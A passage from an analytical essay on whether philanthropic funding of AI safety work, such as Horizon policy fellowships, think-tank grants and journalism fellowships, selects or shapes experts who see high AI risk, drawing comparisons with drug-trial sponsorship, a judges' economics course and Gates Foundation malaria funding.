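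That incentive will probably grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion in annual donations, roughly 20 times the total in the 2026 column, though only some of it would go to AI safety. TNW points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI would then rise and fall with the share prices of the companies being scrutinized. Donors whose fortunes depend on those shares might still support a ban, but critics could hardly say they had a financial reason to exaggerate the danger.

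### The pause advocates' complaint

The people who campaign hardest for a halt accuse the largest funder of the opposite bias. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems. Holly Elmore, a former researcher at the EA think tank Rethink Priorities, runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US. She writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, and that it did so to serve Anthropic's interests. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, written for a forum's donation contest, she said that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons".

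Elmore's account is good evidence that she asked for funding and didn't get it, but much weaker evidence of why. She offers no document or admission to support her account of the motive, and Muehlhauser has written that most guesses he sees about why Open Philanthropy declined a grant are wrong. A reader who replied to her suggested that the reason was disagreement about how well a mass movement would work and how much safety research can achieve inside the companies. Still, the difference in funding is large. PauseAI US put its annual budget at $440,000. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, would cover that budget for more than 360 years.

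Other funders supported the campaign. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), and the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to Elmore's group. Support from Tallinn's side of the field was less dependable. Elmore reported in *AMA* (2024) that her group had received several early grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing in its main round, and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Ordinary members of the movement seem to have been friendlier to the campaign than the movement's biggest donor was, since PauseAI US ranked well in one of the forum's donation contests, though it narrowly missed the prize money.

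Elmore's complaint weakens the charge against the funders more than most of the funders' own replies do. She and the industry critics both say donors decide which views earn money and respect in the field. The critics say this has made experts too eager to stop AI, while she says it has made them too willing to work with the companies that build it. Both could be partly right if funding made people more worried about AI and also less willing to support drastic remedies.

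### What Coefficient Giving says about regulation

In its recent public statements, Coefficient describes the danger as urgent but is vague about the remedy. Oehlsen writes that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world is not ready for it. She wants to give more money, faster, to people working on safety. Berger writes that Coefficient has no "single theory of change for how to make AI go well" and funds a range of work that would help in many possible futures. Neither asks for a pause or a ban.

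The funders are open to regulation. Coefficient's call for proposals on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered rules and oversight, legal liability and international agreements, according to the grants database Granted AI. Muehlhauser has said that AI companies need "substantial regulatory guardrails", and that grantees regularly propose policies that nearly all the leading companies oppose. But he also said that his organisation's AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that grantees often disagreed, sometimes advocating nearly opposite policies.

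Tuna compared AI to nuclear energy in comments to Forbes India, saying that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear energy almost "out of existence". In her view, more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She treats the near-disappearance of nuclear power as a cautionary tale, so the couple probably don't want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

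In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, worried that campaigning for a pause at that time might produce only a partial one. Researchers would leave the countries that stopped for those that had not, or governments would ban large training runs while companies went on improving chips and algorithms. Development could then restart through methods that the ban did not cover, or behind safety measures that looked good but were not enough. His worry that a pause would end too easily is almost the reverse of the critics' fear of a ban that nobody can lift.

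Some of Coefficient's staff hold views compatible with the Statement. Muehlhauser wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence "under anything close to current conditions", everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power, though he is less certain once he takes other people's views into account. He also wanted people with even bleaker views to argue for them loudly, because he thought lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. These views don't commit him to a ban, but someone who holds them could easily support one until conditions change.

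### How far the funders act as one

Critics often treat the funders as a single body. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, calls organisations with ties to EA a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes a coordinated network and names Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, though its president is Tegmark. Leading figures in the movement reply, correctly, that it has no leader, but donors can still work toward the same goals without one.

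The funders have a good deal in common. Moskovitz and Tuna gave the Future of Life Institute $1 million about a decade ago, Moskovitz and Tallinn still support some of the same projects, and most of the larger funders hire from the same small movement. If one of them rejects an applicant for thinking the risk is negligible, the next may well do the same. When considering how funding affects the selection of experts, it is fair to treat Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as closely related, though this is much less true of the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

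The funders want different policies. The Future of Life Institute organised the call for a prohibition. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits, off-switches and committees with veto power, all of which would restrict AI without necessarily banning it. His fund supplied about 6 per cent of the money in the 2025 column and would supply less than 2 per cent in 2026. Counting the institute's own grants would raise the share from donors who want tight restrictions, but Coefficient alone expects to commit more than 30 times as much as Tallinn's fund in 2026.

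The funders would probably disagree about the Statement's ban. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether anyone could safely build superintelligence today, which is closer to what scientists must decide under the consensus condition. A critic therefore needs to show only that the funders' shared belief in the danger has shaped who counts as an expert, not that they want a ban.

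## Policy fellowships and think-tank grants in Washington

Washington offers the best-documented test of the second premise, that the donors' money selects or shapes people who see high risk. In 2021 Open Philanthropy set up a fellowship to pay technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and it openly sought applicants who shared its long-term concerns. Nobody has published data on whether the fellowship made fellows more worried about AI.

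### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, now runs the fellowship. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that people who understood AI but had never worked in policy were risky hires for CSET, and that he knew of few programmes to train them. Open Philanthropy hosted his project for its first cycle, and Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022.

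Horizon recruits through university careers offices, campus talks and an effective altruism jobs board, which listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts until they and an office choose each other, and work there full time for one or two years. Recent fellows earned $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

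The host office gets an expert without paying a salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Such fellows are in demand. When Open Philanthropy advertised the first fellowships, it noted that TechCongress, a similar scheme, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, put Horizon's placement rate at 100 per cent. Whoever selects the fellows therefore largely decides who goes to Washington, though the fellows and offices decide together who works where.

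The fellowship is small. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from more than 85 in the previous year's notice, carried in Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. This suggests cohorts of roughly 15 to 20 people. Horizon's other programmes reach more people. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's own count of over 150 people helped into technology policy by the end of 2025. Its newest programme, the Career Accelerator, is a remote course that offers career grants of up to $100,000. Horizon hopes to take 100 to 150 people a year, according to Mediabistro's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, so the course could soon take as many people each year as the fellowship has in total.

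### Who pays for Horizon

Horizon's tax filings, copied in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show revenue of $11.9 million in 2022, $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. It spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with $20 million in assets. That would cover nearly four years of spending at the same rate, so Horizon can risk displeasing a donor.

Horizon's first funding seems to have come entirely from one source. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11,837,990 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together these equal Horizon's 2022 revenue to the dollar, although Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023. Grantable also dates $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to 2022, but the other two grants already account for all of that year's revenue. Later donors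 are harder to trace. In 2024 about $11.2 million, most of that year's revenue, came through three charities that host donor-advised funds. People recommend gifts from these accounts, but only the charity's name appears in the filings. It is unclear whether any of this money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

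Horizon says it refuses money from anyone who seems to want to influence specific policy outcomes. This rule is sensible, but it would not exclude a donor who wanted the government to employ more people with a certain outlook. In 2021 Open Philanthropy described its purpose in similar terms, saying it wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated work".

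### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead his work on AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

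Some of these connections were weaker than they appeared. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had spent most of the placement on work related to a law on computer chips and scientific research. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists Brookings, Carnegie and other think tanks, rather than government offices, as the hosts of several fellows in the first cohort.

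Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. She also thought licences would protect the big companies that could afford to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Politico found many experts who disputed his claim about the rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said they looked "like picking winners".

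Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called fears of AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction". A spokesperson for the think tank RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funds, said that analysts could and should discuss catastrophe alongside AI's other effects. Venkatasubramanian doubted that Congress could do the same, because its attention to technology is so brief that campaigners get "one shot". He may well be right, but a fellow who takes up too much of a senator's time could still have a sound estimate of the risk.

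Raji also said that groups working on present harms could not match the donors' money or organisation. Those groups have since gained some funding. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes awards to groups that, among other things, hold technology companies to account for their economic effects. The grants total about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI and security work in August 2026 alone.

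Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, objected to the arrangement itself, arguing that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests or draft laws from which it might gain. Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices, and Levine said it was "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated anyone involved. Stretton called the fellows the AI industry's staffers, although their funder was a foundation with ties to AI companies rather than an AI company. Open Philanthropy had in fact listed drafting legislation among a congressional fellow's tasks. But Stretton's rule would block much more than Horizon. Open Philanthropy cited a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health policy fellowship as a partial model, and if Congress adopted the rule,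 a health foundation could hardly pay fellows to work on health.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly separate foundation. Levine answered that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the project, but this did not meet Skaggs's request for disclosure. Horizon's connection to Open Philanthropy was never secret. Politico found much of its material on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy published the names of the 2022 fellows with their hosts. Skaggs's request was still reasonable, because a voter would have had to know where to look, and the donor-advised funds have since made Horizon's backers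 harder to identify.

### RAND and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on fellowships. It gave CSET $55 million before the centre opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. According to Politico, these grants made up nearly all of CSET's funding. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and a month later it added $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and Politico calls him a "luminary" of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $6 million on the same terms, and Matheny allocated the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

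Both think tanks said the money had not affected their conclusions. RAND's spokesperson pointed to strict rules against influence by funders. CSET's spokesperson said that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Such discretion protects a think tank from a donor who wants a particular finding, but less so from one who chooses the person in charge. Open Philanthropy had backed Matheny's work since CSET's launch and knew his outlook well. Its grants to RAND gave someone who already shared its concerns more money to hire people, so they did not need to change his mind.

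Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico also describes as an effective altruist, was promoting a licensing plan at about the time of the first RAND grant. On 19 April 2023 he emailed it to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was unfinished and the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The request for secrecy looks bad, but the timing is weak evidence that the money produced the plan. Alstott had probably started it before April, and people do not usually promote a donor's opinion privately, without their employer's name, unless they share it.

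The funder has since moved closer to government. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee its work on American AI policy and its government relations. He came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient had supported early on. Coefficient will now find it harder to claim, as Muehlhauser once did, that its AI staff leave almost all advocacy to grantees.

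### Whom the fellowship looked for

The best evidence that the fellowship selected people for their outlook comes from Open Philanthropy's early application materials. Besides seniority, its 2021 call for applications sought "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", aptitude for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Applicants also had to explain in up to 200 words how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Assessors would not have asked about this alignment under the blind grants that define the test for pessimist capture.

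Open Philanthropy used softer language a year later, in a document last updated in August 2022 that Politico found. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests "in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 the passage no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Spokespeople for both organisations then said that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

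These statements can be partly reconciled. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely. The fellowship recruited for biosecurity as well as AI, so a biologist who feared engineered pandemics but thought the idea of extinction from AI absurd could honestly have answered the 2022 description. But the 2021 wording went further. Longtermism is a moral outlook, and someone who rejected it would have struggled to claim "alignment" with an organisation's longtermist priorities. Someone who thought talk of catastrophe was a distraction from discrimination or job losses would probably not have applied. The spokespeople's denial was in the present tense, so it could have been true in 2023 even if it was not true of the first cohort. Levine could also truthfully say that Open Philanthropy did not screen candidates itself if consultants did so using criteria published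 in its name.

The passage may be missing because Horizon dropped the preference when it became independent, or because it kept the preference but removed an awkward sentence. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the fellows held diverse views about existential risk, but he gave no figures.

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out to Politico that other organisations pay for technology fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long sent scientists to work in government, and TechCongress does the same for technologists. In a 2021 question-and-answer session, a reader asked Open Philanthropy how its scheme would differ from theirs. The organisers expected a fellow's experience to be very similar, but said that in selecting fellows they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.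 The comparison with AAAS and TechCongress is therefore a better reply to Stretton's complaint about outside salaries than to the charge about how fellows are selected.

Venkatasubramanian called Open Philanthropy's approach "the same playbook" as that of Eric Schmidt, who had built his own network of influence in Washington. In this playbook, a rich person pays to place people in useful positions. If he is right, the practice is not unique to effective altruism, though it could still be harmful.

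Horizon has also funded fellows it did not select. Cause IQ lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. An organisation interested only in placing believers in AI risk would have little reason to fund programmes that select on other criteria. In 2026 Horizon ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that past participants had gone on to that foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

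The fellows' careers are varied. According to Open Philanthropy, one member of the 2022 cohort had led research for H. R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and danced professionally. But people with different careers and party loyalties can share an opinion about AI risk, and the fellows' biographies don't include their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

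### Export controls and newsrooms

Conservative journalists took up the subject in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* used export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, as its main example. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

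This shows that fellows worked on matters their funders care about, but not that they changed what the offices did. National security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have chosen a fellow who could help with a bill he already wanted. The Examiner also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. These essays show that not every fellow accepts such arguments, but the group's average view could still have shifted a lot.

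The Examiner made a similar complaint about the press in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and its donors also included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The center had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Reporters influence which experts the public hears from, though they do not judge whether an AI system is safe.

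The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It reported no comparison with other journalists covering AI, who also write a great deal about what can go wrong, and it acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers. The topics it treated as suspicious included deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, eating disorders and the energy that data centres use. Most of these are present-day harms of the kind that Raji thinks the donors' money draws attention away from. The work of Tarbell's fellows can't be proof both that the donors have made reporters write about such harms and that they have reduced coverage of them.

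Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that donors had no control over what the fellows wrote and that the newsrooms had complete autonomy. The Tarbell fellow at NBC News covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which is the kind of disclosure Skaggs wanted from Congress.

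### The comparison nobody has made

Horizon and its supporters have tracked participants' careers. Founders Pledge interviewed current and former fellows and reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but said it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on their careers with confidence. Nearly 90 per cent of people at an earlier Horizon workshop said it had made them more excited about working in policy, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Neither result is evidence about whether participants became more worried about AI.

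Horizon could find that out by asking all applicants for a risk estimate, hiding the answers from the people choosing the fellows, and asking everyone again two years later. Suppose 100 people apply and 10 get in. The figures below are invented.

| | 10 fellows | 90 rejected applicants | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk estimate on applying | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Average risk estimate two years later | 24% | 12% | 13.2% |

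The fellows started 9 points above the average applicant, which measures how far selection favoured worried people. Their average then rose by 4 points, while that of the rejected applicants rose by 2, perhaps because of news that everyone had read. The fellowship would therefore account for about 2 points of the fellows' rise. In this example selection explains most of the difference, and a critic who accused Horizon of indoctrinating its fellows would be mostly wrong about the cause but right that the group was unusually pessimistic.

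Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison because fellows may be better informed or more ambitious. Comparing fellows who barely got in with applicants who barely missed would help, but the cohorts are so small that collecting enough cases would take years. Fellows might also become more worried because of something they learned in government. If AAAS or TechCongress fellows in similar offices changed their minds by the same amount, the job would be a better explanation than Horizon's training or its donors. The study would still miss people who saw the advertisement on an effective altruism jobs board and decided the fellowship was not meant for them. Horizon could estimate how many people were deterred this way by surveying qualified people who never applied.

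If the results showed that Horizon's fellows started with the same estimates as the other applicants and changed their minds no more than the others did, critics could no longer cite Horizon as evidence for the second premise, even if Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all of it.

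## How funding can tilt a field without changing anyone's mind

A donor can make a field more pessimistic by adding people to it. Suppose 100 researchers study AI risk and 20 of them think the risk is high. A donor pays for 50 new posts, and 40 of the people who get them think the risk is high. The field now has 150 researchers, of whom 60 think the risk is high, so their share has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change in a group's average opinion that comes from who joins or stays.

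How much of the increase counts as pessimist capture depends on who would have got the posts if the donor had ignored applicants' views.

| | Researchers | See high risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| After the donor's actual hiring | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| After blind hiring, if 20% of applicants see high risk | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| After blind hiring, if 50% of applicants see high risk | 150 | 45 | 30% |

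The donor's choices account for all 20 points of the rise if applicants resemble the existing field, but only 10 if half the applicants are already worried, which is plausible for jobs in AI safety. If 20 of the calmer researchers then leave for lack of money, the share of worried researchers rises further, from 40 to 46 per cent.

The tilt also depends on how widely one defines the field, because a donor can greatly change the balance of opinion in a small speciality while barely affecting the discipline around it. If the same 40 worried and 10 calm people joined a profession of 10,000 computer scientists, 20 per cent of whom saw high risk, that share would rise only to 20.3 per cent.

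### How drug companies tilted heart research

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that something similar happened in heart medicine. Cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and many believed that drugs to suppress it would save lives. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that they greatly increased patients' chances of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

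Researchers had disagreed from the start about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The companies preferred to work with researchers who used the faster method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. Researchers with other views attended but did not give the talks on measuring effectiveness. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

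Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his views. But the money helped him publish a great deal, and prolific researchers like him wrote the textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were counting irregular heartbeats.

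### The model step by step

A sceptic might still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced the researchers, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which that could not happen.

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. In the main simulations, treatment A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and treatment B 45 per cent. A stands for giving no drug, and B for giving the harmful one.
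2. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment they think is better, at first between 50 and 100 times. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Researchers measure success in different ways, so each has a personal success rate for each treatment, drawn at random around the true rate. Some have methods that make B look better than A.
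4. A company funds anyone whose method makes B look good enough. If the threshold is 3 percentage points above B's true rate, for example, it funds those whose method puts B above 48 per cent. Funded researchers can run an extra 20 or 100 trials per round.
5. About once every 50 rounds, a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and the most productive researchers are the most likely to be copied.

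Example figures illustrate how large an effect the last two steps can have. If the method-dependent rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 24 per cent of researchers would start with a method that favoured the worse treatment. If 19 researchers remain after one leaves, and each runs 75 trials per round, each has a 5.3 per cent chance of passing on their method to the newcomer. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more trials, that researcher's chance rises to 11.5 per cent.

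In the simulations, even modest funding from a company made researchers considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Researchers sometimes went wrong even without a company, because differences in method could mislead them. When everyone used the same method, however, the company had nobody to favour and its funding did no harm.

The money never changes the recipients' beliefs or methods. Other researchers do change their minds, because they see many results from the funded methods and take them at face value. The model therefore combines selection with honest persuasion, whereas everyone's opinion stayed fixed in the hiring example. It also doesn't need a permanently biased researcher, unlike the same authors' cruder 2015 model in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, where one such researcher could keep an honest community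 from ever settling on the truth.

### How well the model fits AI risk

Researchers study AI risk in different ways, so a funder can choose which methods to support. Some researchers reason about what a future superintelligence would want, while others trust only experiments on existing systems, and the two approaches can lead to very different risk estimates. Funding also strongly affects who enters the field, since donors pay for training programmes as well as research. A funded organisation can hire assistants, who learn its methods and later apply for their own grants.

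The funding rule fits AI philanthropy less well. Drug companies could see which methods favoured their products and had a clear reason to pay for them, whereas philanthropists don't sell a product that benefits when AI looks dangerous. But the model only requires that a funder consistently prefer one kind of researcher, whatever its motive. The early call for applications to what became the Horizon fellowship showed such a preference, though not every AI safety grant necessarily works that way.

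Holman and Bruner's model fits AI risk least well in its treatment of evidence. Its researchers can try a treatment thousands of times and count the successes, but nobody can build a thousand superintelligences to see how many escape control. Researchers can test today's AI systems repeatedly, but they disagree about how far the results apply to much more capable ones.

This difference weakens one part of the mechanism, because funded AI researchers cannot produce large numbers of trial results about superintelligence, so outsiders have less reason to be persuaded by the volume of their work. It also strengthens another part, because the field has no equivalent of the 1989 trial, which many industry-funded cardiologists helped lead and which proved their side wrong. A tilt produced by hiring could therefore last much longer in AI risk research than it did in cardiology.

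The model also assumes that the selective funder backs the wrong answer. A funder that favoured methods pointing to the better treatment would presumably help the community find it sooner. Holman and Bruner don't include a second selective funder that favours the opposite answer, as AI companies may do when they hire safety researchers.

### Why neutral money may not help

Holman and Bruner found in simulations that having a neutral body, such as a government science agency, fund researchers on merit could make the problem worse. Their simulated agency funded anyone who ran more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who ran 60 trials unaided and 20 more with company money would reach 80 and qualify, so the company's choice of whom to fund also affected who received public grants. When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, its money made the community considerably more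 reliable.

A government that gave AI safety grants to the researchers with the most publications could make the same mistake, because philanthropic money helped produce many of those publications. Even the blind grants in the test for pessimist capture would be only partly neutral if assessors relied on track records from a period when donors were already choosing researchers by outlook. A fairer scheme might discount earlier funding, or reserve some grants for people who had never received any, though experienced researchers would understandably resent having their best work ignored.

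Regulation offers another remedy. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that drug approval rules make it harder for companies to skew research by limiting the variety of methods. If a regulator requires trials to measure deaths, a company gains little by favouring scientists who measure heartbeats instead. AI risk research has no comparable agreed test, and imposing one too early could exclude the method that turns out to be right.

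### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine also has the largest body of evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review updated in 2017, Lundh and four colleagues pooled the findings of papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

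Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 industry studies to do so. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. For harms, the interval was so wide (0.64 to 2.93) that they could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

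On most standard checks for bias, the reviewers found no difference between industry-funded studies and the others. The industry studies were more often satisfactory on blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the gap. A grantee's careful methods therefore do not rule out a tilt, in AI risk research or any other field.

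The review cannot separate selection from influence, because it compares studies rather than following the same researchers before and after they received money. Part of the gap may also have an innocent cause, since companies have good reason to run expensive trials of drugs they already expect to work. But the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that funding influenced how researchers wrote up their findings, though only six papers had data on this.

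*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the pattern has persisted, with 92 per cent of trials paid for entirely by industry favouring the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Industry funding of trials is more like an AI company testing its own model than a charity paying for research on catastrophe, because the company profits directly from a reassuring result.

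### A course that changed judges' minds

The best evidence that outside money can change the behaviour of experienced professionals comes from American courts. From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran intensive two-week courses, funded largely by pro-business foundations and corporations. The institute paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Milton Friedman and other eminent economists taught the courses. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

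*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) could largely rule out selection by the organisers, because the institute admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis and often had more applicants than places. The paper compared judges' rulings before and after the course with rulings over the same period by colleagues who attended in other years. Courts generally assign cases at random, so a change in a judge's rulings was unlikely to come from a change in the cases.

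After the course, appeal court judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental regulators. Lower court judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. Across economics cases, Ash and colleagues' most cautious estimate implies that the course changed about 9 per cent of the votes that would otherwise not have been conservative. They calculate that it could account for about a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

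These results have weaknesses. In some versions of the analysis, but not others, judges were already turning against the regulators before they took the course. The effect on language faded over time, and the results for appeal courts depended on giving each judge equal weight within a year, however many cases they heard. Still, the study is much stronger evidence of influence than a list of donors and recipients.

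The course's influence on judges isn't necessarily evidence of corruption. It taught mainstream economics, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was no ally of big business, praised it warmly. Some judges may have learned something true that improved their rulings. Ash and colleagues suggest that the course's academic rigour made it more persuasive, because sceptical judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. Donors can move opinion by paying honest teachers whose subject tends to favour the donors' conclusions.

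The study's findings apply better to congressional staff and other generalists who first learn about AI risk in a donor-funded course than to researchers who have spent years on the subject and already know the main arguments.

### The malaria chief's complaint

Global health is a closer parallel, because a single philanthropy came to dominate a small field there too. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, sent his director general a memo about the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008) reported that the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s annual spending from all sources had been as low as $84 million.

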